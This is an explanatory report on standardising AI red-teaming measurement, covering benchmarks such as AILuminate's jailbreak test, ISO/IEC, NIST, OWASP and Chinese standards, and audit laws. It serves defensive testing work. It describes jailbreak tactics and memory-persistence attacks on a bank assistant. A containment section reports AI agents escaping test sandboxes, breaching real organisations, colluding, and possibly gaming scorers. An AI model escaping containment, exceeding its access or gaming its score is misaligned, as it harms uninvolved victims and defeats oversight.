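In 2018 NIST reported that the most accurate face recognition software failed to find the matching photograph in 0.2% of searches, down from 4% in 2014. NIST attributed the improvement to deep neural networks, which were transforming image recognition in general. The tests may also have encouraged progress, since vendors advertise their NIST results, but the figures don't show how much of the improvement was due to the tests.

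During the pandemic, NIST changed its face recognition test by digitally adding masks to photographs. In July 2020 it reported error rates of 5% to 50% on these images for software written before the pandemic. Later that year it found that some newer software did much better. Developers had a strong commercial reason to solve the problem even without the test, because people were now wearing masks. But the masked photographs gave developers and their customers a common way to see whose software had succeeded.

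NIST also keeps the Software Assurance Reference Dataset, a public collection of programs with known flaws. Developers of code-scanning tools use it to check which flaws their tools detect. NIST marks faulty entries as deprecated instead of deleting them, so people can still interpret old results. Many of the programs are small and artificial, so a tool that finds their flaws may do worse on a large commercial program. The dataset lets toolmakers test their tools on the same programs, but its existence is not evidence that their customers' software became safer.

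Both fields also have an advantage over AI red teaming. Whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, but reasonable people can disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was harmful. The photographs in the main accuracy tests also stay the same however the software responds, whereas an adaptive attacker changes tactics in response to the chatbot.

### NIST's AITE programme

In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies the secret-data approach to AI models more widely (NIST, 2026). Data providers supply original datasets that nobody else can access, each with a task for models to perform. Model providers submit models, and NIST runs them on this unseen data and scores them all with the same metrics. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores with measures of uncertainty.

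According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks use image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of them is a red-teaming task, because they test whether a model analyses images correctly and nobody tries to make it misbehave.

The programme began with results from a single model. NIST intends to expand it through four phases to hundreds of tasks, but will accept very few new tests and models in the first phase. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, and state that NIST does not endorse any product. They add that NIST protects the data and models it receives as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

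AITE could later include red-teaming data. A group of banks might supply attack goals based on real fraud attempts, which they would not want to publish. NIST would then need attackers or attack software, a judge for disputed replies, and a way to test whole applications with their filters and tools. Participation would still be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could decline to take part.

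### AILuminate's jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons has come closer to a reference test for red teaming. Its AILuminate safety benchmark tests models with single, undisguised prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and privacy. In October 2025, MLCommons added a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, described in *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025).

The text version of the test starts with 1,200 prompts from the public practice set and records how often each system gives an unsafe reply. Software then rewrites every prompt using each of the chosen attack tactics, which are known methods such as role play or translation, and repeats the test. The main result is the "resilience gap", the difference between a system's share of safe replies before and after the attacks. MLCommons keeps the chosen tactics secret and plans to use hidden prompts as well in version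 1.0.

Across 39 systems, the average share of safe replies fell from 79.9% to 60.1%. MLCommons grades each system by comparing its share of unsafe replies with that of a reference system. The grade boundaries in *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* imply that about 15.4% of the reference system's replies were unsafe.

| Grade | Unsafe replies compared with the reference system | Share of unsafe replies |
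|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fixed target, no comparison | 0.1% or less |
| Very good | Less than half as many | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times as many | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times as many | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | More than three times as many | Above 46.3% |

Under attack, 35 of the 39 systems received a lower grade than before, and none did better than Good. A system could fail on more than a fifth of the attack prompts and still be graded Good, though a buyer might reasonably take that grade to mean that failures are rare. The grades are relative to a reference system, and they would change if MLCommons chose a stronger one.

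The results also depend on which tactics the benchmark includes. It gives them all equal weight, so adding weak ones improves a system's score. Suppose two tactics each succeed 60% of the time and 17 others each succeed 20% of the time. The average is about 24%, but a fraudster who knew which tactics worked would use those two and succeed 60% of the time. Goel and colleagues recognise that the choice of tactics is critical and do not present the grades as an assessment of risk.

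### The judge's effect on the resilience gap

The judge is another weak point. Goel and colleagues tested it on a labelled set of 921 items that they had altered with the attack tactics, and it missed 17.1% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. MLCommons acknowledges that these error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

The published averages suggest that the judge's false-positive rate was lower on ordinary prompts than on the labelled attack prompts. If it had wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe replies to the ordinary prompts, the average share of replies it counted as unsafe could not have been as low as 20.1%.

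This matters because the resilience gap is a comparison between those halves. Under attack, the judge counted 39.9% of replies as unsafe. The correction for judge error gives:

(0.399 − 0.297) / (0.829 − 0.297) = about 19%

If, on ordinary prompts, the judge missed the same share of unsafe replies but wrongly flagged only about 5% of safe ones, the corrected share of unsafe replies there would also be about 19%, and the average gap would disappear. MLCommons therefore needs to measure the judge's errors separately in each half before anyone can rely on the size of the gap. This calculation does not show that the attacks had no effect, because the 5% is an assumption and the labelled set may not match the replies in the full test.

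Comparing systems with a reference system helps with errors that affect every system equally. It does not solve this problem, because MLCommons uses the same grade boundaries before and after the attacks.

### Who uses AILuminate

MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 109 models tested across the AILuminate benchmarks and lists dozens of organisations that have contributed to the working group, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These figures suggest interest, but a company can send an engineer to a working group without changing how it tests its own products.

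The 39 systems in the jailbreak test are even weaker evidence of uptake. MLCommons chose them from the 100 highest-ranked open models on a public leaderboard and skipped any that failed to run. It also published the results without naming the systems, so buyers could not use them to choose a model and developers did not have to defend their grades. MLCommons planned to release version 1.0, with named results, in the first quarter of 2026, but does not appear to have done so. In June 2026 its website still listed the jailbreak benchmark as a draft.

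MLCommons reports that two standards cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. These citations may make more firms aware of the benchmarks, but they do not require any firm to use them.

The industry gained another safety measure on 1 December, when Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index based on four public evaluations and one of the company's own. None of the five is AILuminate. NVIDIA and Microsoft, both listed as MLCommons contributors, helped develop the accompanying list of risks.

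The two also reward different behaviour. Artificial Analysis combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers. AILuminate counts only unsafe replies, so a model that refused everything could get its top grade. A developer could therefore make changes that score better on one measure and worse on the other, and the organisation behind each measure could defend its scoring method.

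### Joint tests by government institutes

AILuminate and AITE put one organisation in charge of running the test. Government AI institutes have tried the harder task of getting several organisations to test in the same way. Their international network, founded in November 2024, has run three joint exercises.

In their first joint test, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes documented their methods so that they could compare them, and tested the same model on two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot. The network concluded that small differences in method can greatly affect results, so using the same model was not enough to make the results comparable.

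The network's later guidance lists several decisions on which testers can differ, including how to format the prompts, query the model and score its replies. Two institutes using the same dataset could make different choices on all three unless it comes with a detailed protocol.

The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Testers cannot hold the wording constant, because every translation changes it. A translated request may sound more polite or more suspicious than the original, and the judge may make more mistakes in one language than in another.

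The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents for data leakage, fraud and cybersecurity risks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that three of the network's members ran the cybersecurity evaluations. With agents, the simulated mailboxes, files and tools can also differ between test environments, as they did in the later Korean and Singaporean test of data leakage. An agent may therefore reach a step in one environment that it never reaches in another.

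The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has since written guidance based on its experience. Its *Best Practice* advises testers to always use the same scoring criteria and judges when they compare models. It allows them to vary prompts and settings if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

That guidance covers automated evaluations and explicitly excludes red teaming, but the same reasoning applies to adaptive attacks, which testers have to fit to each system. Testers can still share attack goals, resource limits and judging rules. A reference dataset for red teaming could therefore include goals and expert-labelled replies for checking judges, without requiring every tester to use the same attack text.

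### Same procedure, same score or same safety

Bringing firms into line could mean that they follow the same procedure, get the same score when they test the same system, or build systems that are equally safe in use. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others.

The evidence is strongest that reference datasets lead to firms being tested by the same procedure, at least when one body runs the test, as NIST does for face recognition and MLCommons does for AILuminate. But firms may not follow that procedure in their own tests. Researchers who ran AgentDojo themselves chose different attacks and different numbers of tasks, even though they used the same version.

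The same score is harder to achieve, because different testers would have to examine the same system and get results that agree within their margins of error. The first joint exercise is evidence that such agreement is not automatic, even among government institutes that want to cooperate. Commercial vendors have less time to compare methods and may have reasons to prefer different results. Fixing the goals, attempts, settings and judge should bring their scores closer together, though skilled human testers will still find different attacks.

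There is no good evidence that a reference dataset would make firms' systems equally safe in practice. Two systems with the same AILuminate grade can have unsafe-reply rates as far apart as 8% and 23%. Even two models with identical scores could differ in safety when used, if one bank restricts its assistant to the logged-in customer's records and another gives its assistant access to every account.

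MLCommons offers car safety ratings as a precedent. It says that cars with five stars rose from almost none to over 86% of one large market over several decades. This suggests that manufacturers built cars that did well in the tests, but showing how many lives the ratings saved would require accident records, and MLCommons cites no study. AI systems are also harder to protect than cars in one respect, because attackers search for their weak points.

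No published study appears to have tested whether a reference dataset for AI red teaming changes how firms test their systems or how safe those systems become. An organization that maintains a reference dataset could study this by giving half of a group of volunteer firms early access to a new one. After a year, independent testers could compare the two groups' testing methods and attack their products with techniques not in the dataset. If the firms with early access scored better on the dataset but no better against the new attacks, they would have learned to pass the test without making their products safer.

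## What standards bodies have published so far

For the bank's two vendors to report comparable figures, a standard would have to set a metric (what to count and how to calculate it) and either a dataset or a rule for building one. To certify that the bank's assistant was fit to launch, the standard would also need a pass mark. As of early December 2026, no formal standards body outside China appears to have published a red teaming document that sets any of these. Most of the relevant documents are drafts, and most describe steps to follow. China has set minimum numbers of test questions and minimum scores.

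### The ISO/IEC specification on red teaming

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together through a committee called SC 42. Their planned document on red teaming is TS 42119-7, part of a series on testing AI. ISO/IEC registered the project on 15 April 2025 at stage 20.00, which means only that the committee had added it to its work programme; published documents are at stage 60.60. The German standards institute, DIN, still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026 (*ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*). A joint group from SC 42 and SC 7, the software engineering committee, is responsible for it.

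The planned scope covers terminology, risks and attack vectors, how to plan and run an exercise, how to report findings, and when to red team during a system's life. It applies to every type of AI system. It does not mention a metric, a dataset or a pass mark.

The scope of TS 42119-7 also offers only "guidance", whereas the scopes of two other parts of the series offer "requirements and guidance". ISO documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and a certifier can check only the requirements. If the final text keeps to this scope, Vendor A could truthfully say that it followed TS 42119-7, but the bank could not ask a certifier to confirm that. Shared definitions would still be useful, because the two vendors might then mean the same thing by "attempt".

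South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) is editing the document, according to Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*. In a June 2026 paper, ETRI researchers set out a three-phase method for red teaming and mapped it to ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2, a software testing standard. The researchers are close to the drafting, but other committee members may not share all their views.

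The 29119-2 standard describes testing at three levels: an organisation's general testing policy, the management of one test project, and the tests themselves. Much of the bank's exercise fits this structure. Agreeing the scope and threat model is test planning, building a copy of the assistant with invented customers is setting up the test environment, and writing up a leaked balance is incident reporting.

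Test design fits red teaming less well, because a conventional tester usually writes down an input and the expected result before running the test, while a red teamer often chooses the next message after reading the last reply. The vendor could still set the attack goals, success criteria and stopping rule in advance, and record the messages during the test.

### Identifying weaknesses or measuring them

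The ETRI paper treats it as an open question whether red teaming should only identify weaknesses or also measure them. In an account of the 42119 series, ETRI describes red teaming as exploratory, aggressive testing that tries different attacks to find a system's limits. The scope of TS 42119-7 is consistent with that view, since it covers reporting findings but not calculating a rate.

A team that wants to identify weaknesses should drop attack goals that lead nowhere and pursue the promising ones. If it wants to estimate a success rate, it should keep working on the goals it started with, because dropping the hard ones inflates the result. Suppose Vendor B starts with 200 goals, abandons 100 as unpromising and achieves 30 of the others. It could report a 30% success rate, although it achieved only 15% of its original goals.

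Scoring adds little to exploratory work, so the committee could make measurement optional but still require any vendor that publishes a rate to report how many goals it abandoned.

### The general part and the planned part 8

ISO published TS 42119-2, *Overview of testing AI systems*, in November 2025 (ISO, 2025). Later parts of the 42119 series will build on it. It explains how to apply the 29119 software testing standards to AI, with testers choosing tests based on the risks of the particular system.

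The techniques include adversarial testing, which uses inputs designed to deceive a model, and drift testing, which checks whether a model's performance falls as conditions change. ETRI describes the document as a general standard that underlies more specific ones, such as the one on red teaming. Because TS 42119-2 contains requirements, a company could claim to conform to it. But companies choose their tests by risk, so two banks with different customers should often run different tests, and conformity would not make their results comparable.

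The planned part 8 comes closer to measurement. It covers the quality, including the safety, of generative AI systems that take text and return text. Red teaming is one of its methods, and it will also explain how to analyse and interpret results. Singapore announced the proposal in April 2026. BSI, the British standards body, records it as a new proposal on its page *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. ISO has since listed it as an approved work item, and a working group has prepared a draft.

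Part 8 could therefore include the rules for calculating a rate, which are missing from the scope of TS 42119-7. Because Part 8 builds on TS 42119-7, the committee will have to settle the terms there first. Part 8 covers only text, which could be a problem for the bank, whose assistant also changes customers' accounts. A test that examined only replies would miss a case where the assistant made a payment and then told the customer it wouldn't.

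### NIST's draft on automated benchmarks

In the United States, NIST has concentrated on automated benchmark evaluations, a kind of test related to red teaming. On 30 January 2026 its AI centre, then called CAISI and now CAISSI, released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. The comment period closed on 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

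The draft has three sections, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, but also for people who rely on their reports when buying systems. Following it is voluntary. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

Some of the draft's practices would have helped readers interpret the vendors' figures of 1% and 39.5%. It recommends documenting test settings, considering results for individual items as well as totals, and qualifying any claims based on those results. It also treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The settings it lists include the number of trials per test item, which the evaluator chooses by weighing cost against uncertainty. Vendor A could still choose one attempt and Vendor B 50, but readers of their reports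 would know how many each had used.

The draft covers only automated benchmarks, so even a final version would leave much of red teaming without guidance. In January, NIST said it expected to write voluntary guidelines for additional types of evaluation.

### Objections to AI 800-2

In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University liked the draft's structure but thought it paid too little attention to reliability. They drew on their study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which used over 500 benchmark runs and twelve measures of reliability. They found that accuracy had risen steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability had improved only slightly.

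The researchers use "reliability" to mean that an agent behaves consistently when it repeats a task, copes with small changes in wording or data, and recognises when it is likely to fail, and that its failures have limited consequences. Most benchmarks count a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each, so the researchers asked NIST to recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average.

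They also wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement instead of an optional setting, and used five runs per task themselves. Five runs are enough to show that an agent often changes its behaviour, but they will usually miss rare failures. If an agent fails at a task 1% of the time, five independent runs have about a 5% chance of including a failure.

The researchers were asking NIST to adopt their own framework, and they describe their findings as preliminary. Their evidence on faulty answer keys is still a useful warning. On a customer service benchmark, some agents looked overconfident because the official answers were wrong for tasks they had solved correctly and confidently. After the researchers removed the faulty tasks, nearly every agent's scores for predicting its own success improved.

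The robustness tests in the Princeton proposals mostly involve accidental problems, such as a reworded request, reordered data or a server error, whereas an attacker searches for the particular wording that works. NIST could accept all the proposals and still have no method for measuring adaptive attacks.

Civil rights groups raised a different objection, that a technically sound evaluation can measure the wrong thing. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations made this point in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA had applied the draft to language models that recommended homes to buyers, looking for racial bias and for "steering", which means directing buyers of different races to different areas. It concluded that the most important decisions came at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure and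 why.

The groups asked NIST to include tests for two kinds of discrimination. One is disparate treatment, in which identical requests get different answers depending on a protected characteristic such as race. The other is disparate impact, in which a system produces worse outcomes for a protected group. The groups also wanted benchmarks for particular fields, including lending, and separate results for each protected group.

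This would matter to the bank if its assistant advised people on loans. A tester could submit the same application twice, changing only the details that suggest the applicant's race. The assistant might resist every attempt to steal a balance and still treat the two applicants differently, so a low attack success rate would not address the groups' concern.

NFHA's own test also supports using people alongside automated scoring. Manual checks found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring missed. The evaluation depended on a judge model whose supplier might withdraw it, so the groups asked for plans to replace such judges. They also recommended human review, red teaming and field testing for high-stakes systems.

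Several of their requests are for NIST to "require" something, which is difficult in a voluntary document. NIST could recommend discrimination tests, but a regulator or a customer's contract would have to make them compulsory. The Princeton researchers also cited aircraft systems, which must meet specific reliability targets before entering service, and suggested that similar thresholds could inform decisions about releasing AI.

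### Custom assessments and NIST's newer work

NIST's next draft, AI 200-2, moved further from a common test by giving organisations a four-stage method for designing assessments to suit their own objectives. The NIST publication *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces the draft, released on 7 August with comments open until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

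The resulting assessment, a "TEVV-Athlon", tests an AI system with a set of events and tools. These produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. To study how well the assistant protects private data, the bank might choose a week of adaptive attacks as one event and a trial with ordinary customers as another.

Each organisation designs its own TEVV-Athlon, unlike a decathlon, in which every athlete competes in the same ten events and receives points from the same table. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), contrasts the TEVV-Athlon with "one-size-fits-all tests". A custom assessment should tell the bank more about its own assistant, but the result will be hard to compare with another bank's.

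A third NIST draft followed on 24 November. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on SP 2400-801 until 22 February. In AI testing, uplift usually means how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. An attack can get past a model's safeguards and still produce almost no uplift, for example if the model gives a forbidden answer that the attacker could have found in a library.

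NIST's centre also works with companies on test data. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from the company's partnership with the centre. DualChem gives agencies shared test material in one field, but the partnership does not make it a NIST standard. NIST's own AITE programme, which uses secret data, began without a red teaming task.

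### The international network's guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which ran the joint tests, includes institutes from nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first best-practice document on 23 July, after a meeting in Seoul.

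NAAIMES (2026) does not cover red teaming, even the kinds that testers can automate, such as checking whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also does not cover how to design new evaluations or interpret results. For the additional problems of testing agents, it refers readers to several other documents, including NIST AI 800-2, which was still a draft.

These exclusions are reasonable for a first document, since the institutes could agree more easily on how to run an existing test than on how to improvise attacks. But they leave the bank's manager with little help interpreting her two results.

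### Practical guides from OWASP, Japan and South Korea

Guides for practitioners give more detail about running an exercise. OWASP (2025) published its first red teaming guide in January 2025, offering a risk-based method for testing models and the applications around them. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), dated 20 October, divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation.

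Several of these phases come from conventional security testing, where persistence means keeping access to a system after breaking in. For the bank's assistant, testers might check whether a malicious instruction saved in its memory still works when the customer returns the next day. A test that started every conversation afresh would miss this.

OWASP wants red teaming exercises to produce reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, the metrics in OWASP's manual are attack success rate, recall, false-positive rate and pass@k. NeuralTrust also says that, under the manual, successful attacks become regression tests that developers rerun after each update to check whether an old weakness has returned.

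This is a step towards measurement, but vendors still have to define each term. Pass@k is normally another name for the best-of-K rate, but two vendors can choose different values of k. Recall could mean a judge's true-positive rate, or the share of a system's weaknesses that the red team found, which is much harder to calculate.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety*, first published in September 2024 and revised in 2025, focuses more on organising the project. It covers forming a team, planning, developing risk and attack scenarios, running the attacks, reporting, and following up on improvements. A bank that had never commissioned an exercise could use it to decide whom to involve and when. The guide does not prescribe a common test set or a success rate that every system must reach.

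South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT issued two guidelines on 8 July 2026, one on major security threats to AI and the other on operating AI red teams, according to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on AI-related cyber threats, red-teaming practices* (2026). The ministry said these threats were increasingly difficult to assess with conventional security frameworks.

A buyer could write any of these guides into a contract, but would have to add its own measurement rules to get comparable figures.

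### The position in Europe

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has published EN 304 223, a security baseline for AI. It requires security testing before an AI system goes into use and recommends independent testers with relevant skills. This gives the bank grounds to demand a test, and perhaps to object if a developer's sales engineers carried it out. The standard does not set a maximum attack success rate.

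CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards organisations, are working through a joint committee, JTC 21, to write standards that support the EU's AI Act. These could have more force than a voluntary guide. If the European Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

The committee is planning a standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282, which was still a draft at the end of 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted special measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. Until the cybersecurity standard is final, a vendor cannot claim that following it satisfies the law.

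### China's numerical requirements

China took a different approach with GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, which is formally voluntary. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, and keeps that document's approach of minimum question banks and pass marks. The figures in TC260-003 were:

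| What the provider tests | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 questions covering 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

With these numbers, a small company knows how many questions it needs, and an inspector can check whether the company has them. The two refusal tests also work well together, because a model that refused everything would pass the test in the second row of the table and fail the one in the third.

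But the pass mark does not make two services comparable, because each provider builds its own question bank. One might write obvious requests for illegal material and another subtle ones. A provider can also adjust its model until it does well on its own questions. Both problems would be smaller if an independent body kept a common, secret bank.

A 90% average can also hide complete failure on some risks. If a provider spread its questions evenly over the 31 risks, its model could fail every question on three of them and still score just over 90% if it answered all the others acceptably. The bank would want a separate result for each risk, especially for privacy.

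Sampling adds some uncertainty. If 900 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, the 95% interval runs from about 88% to 92%, assuming the questions are a random sample of a much larger set. A service with a true rate of 89% would pass about one time in six. A regulator that wanted more confidence could require a larger sample or a higher score.

Meeting the thresholds is also weak evidence that a model can resist persistent attackers. Suppose a model gives an unacceptable answer to each question 10% of the time. It would meet the 90% pass mark on average, but if attempts were independent, someone who asked the same question ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one unacceptable answer.

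The 31 risks reflect Chinese law and policy, including rules on political content. A foreign bank could copy the structure of the test, but it would need its own questions and its own reasons for choosing 90%. Meeting the thresholds shows that a service did acceptably on a large set of prepared questions, but not how hard anyone tried to break it.

### The documents compared

The table gives the latest status found for each document up to early December 2026.

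| Document and issuer | Status | Scope | Metric, dataset or pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-7, ISO/IEC | Approved work item in August 2026 | Red teaming of all AI systems | None in the planned scope |
| TS 42119-2, ISO/IEC | Published November 2025 | Applying software testing standards to AI | No common score or test set; tests depend on the system's risks |
| TS 42119-8, ISO/IEC | Approved work item; working group has a draft | Quality of text-to-text generative AI, including by red teaming | Not settled; will cover analysis of results |
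| AI 800-2, NIST | Draft of January 2026; no final version found | Automated benchmark evaluations | None fixed; advice on choosing and reporting them |
| AI 200-2, NIST | Draft; comments closed 6 October 2026 | Custom assessments of AI systems | None fixed; each organisation chooses |
| SP 2400-801, NIST | Draft of November 2026; comments open until 22 February | Evaluating uplift | None announced for red teaming |
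| Best-practice document, NAAIMES | Published July 2026 | Automated evaluations; excludes red teaming | None for red teaming |
| GenAI Red Teaming Manual 1.0, OWASP | Published October 2026 | Red teaming of models, applications and agents | Names metrics; no common dataset or pass mark announced |
| Red teaming guide, Japan AI Safety Institute | Published 2024, revised 2025 | Planning, running and following up an exercise | None fixed |
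| Red team guideline, South Korean science ministry | Published July 2026 | Operating AI red teams | None announced |
| EN 304 223, ETSI | Published | Baseline security of AI models and systems | Requires testing; no attack success threshold |
| prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC | Draft at the end of 2025 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Not final |
| GB/T 45654-2025, China | In effect since November 2025 | Security of generative AI services | Minimum question banks and pass marks; no common dataset |

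## How a standards body could set a measure

The EU, Illinois and California have passed laws that call for AI testing or audits but leave somebody else to decide what to measure. A standards body that wanted to supply the missing measure would need to agree on vocabulary first and leave any pass mark until last.

### Laws that need a measure

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The article does not specify how many attempts to make, what counts as success or which rate to report. Until a European standard exists, developers can rely on an official code of practice to show that they comply.

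Article 15(2) requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring the accuracy and robustness of high-risk AI systems. The Commission must work with organisations such as metrology institutes, which specialise in measurement. The article does not specify a benchmark.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Large developers are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the very largest models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

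The auditor checks, among other things, whether the developer followed its own published safety framework. But each developer chooses its own risk thresholds. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these do not yet exist for red teaming. One developer could promise a one-try test and another a best-of-50 test, and both could pass. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". A published standard would reduce that problem, because each framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards.

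California's governor signed two related bills in September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set up a process by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and metrics, so two designated organisations could measure the same model differently. Developers do not have to hire one. But if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case.

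The other law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The bank's ordinary red teaming exercise might not count as such an audit. Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". They must also explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

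The California Chamber of Commerce called this bill "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards, Citizen Portal reports. That description is fair, but the lack of standards is also a reason to write them before 2029. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### Agreeing terms and choosing the quantity

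A committee should start with a glossary, because small differences in wording can change a result. Suppose Vendor B counted each message as an attempt and its conversations were ten messages long. Its 50 attempts would become five if the standard counted whole conversations instead. NIST has begun work on vocabulary by asking commenters on its benchmark draft which terms evaluators should use in a standardised way.

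Committees work by consensus, so they may settle on a definition vague enough for every member to accept. To check for this, the committee can give five people the same ten test records and ask them to count the attempts and successes. If their counts differ, the committee needs to rewrite the definition.

The committee next decides what the measure should estimate. A single measure for all AI would be too vague to be useful, so the committee might begin with text assistants that can read and change customers' accounts. For these it could define two figures, the one-try rate and the best-of-10 rate.

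Somebody has to justify the choice of ten. Banks should have a say because they know how many tries their systems allow, fraud investigators because they know what criminals ask for, and customers because they suffer some of the losses. If only developers and testing vendors take part, the committee may choose whatever is cheapest to measure.

### Fixing the protocol

To put these definitions into practice, the protocol specifies how to draw attack goals from a reference dataset, how to configure the target system, which version of the attack software to run and how to judge the replies. It also includes a report form to prevent anyone from leaving out unfavourable figures.

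The hardest choice is how much freedom to give the testers, since fixed attacks make results easier to compare and adaptive ones are more realistic.

One solution is to divide the test in two. Every laboratory first runs the same attacks and calculates the common rate from them. Specialists then spend a fixed number of hours adapting their own attacks to the system, and the laboratory reports their findings separately. A buyer would have to read both parts, because the specialists could find a serious problem even when the common rate is low.

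### Keeping the test contained

The protocol also has to stop the test from reaching anyone else's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

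The victims had not agreed to take part, which is reason enough for a standard to require containment. These escapes can also make the measurement inaccurate. If agents share what they have learned, their attempts are no longer independent, and the usual confidence intervals are too narrow. An agent that reaches the scoring system may raise its score without doing the task.

A standard could require the following:

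- The test runs on a copy of the system with invented customers, and with passwords that do not work anywhere else.
- The laboratory blocks outside connections by default and records any it allows.
- An engineer who did not build the test environment tries to get out of it before testing begins.
- A named person watches the test and has authority to stop it.
- If anything gets out, the laboratory tells the people affected and withdraws any rate that the escape could have changed.

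These rules should cover AI models that carry out attacks as well as the system under attack. Their drawback is that an assistant that normally searches the web will behave less naturally in a sealed environment. The laboratory can provide a simulated web, but it should say so in the report.

The standard needs its own rule for reporting escapes, because the law may not cover them. The Illinois act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but its definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage. If a model got out of a test and copied files from a small company, the incident might not qualify.

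### Running the same test in several laboratories

Once a protocol exists, the committee has to find out whether different laboratories get the same answer with it. Other industries have done this for decades, using the methods in the ISO 5725 series, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*.

The series distinguishes trueness, which is how close the average of many results comes to an accepted reference value, from precision, which is how closely repeated results agree with one another. The two extremes of precision are repeatability and reproducibility. Under repeatability conditions, everything that could influence the result stays the same, including the laboratory. Under reproducibility conditions, some or all of those influences change, as when another laboratory runs the test.

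In an invented trial, six laboratories each test the same frozen copy of an assistant twice and report its best-of-10 rate.

| Laboratory | First result | Second result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 15% | 16% |
| 2 | 28% | 31% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 21% | 22% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 11% | 14% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 6 | 25% | 23% | 24% |

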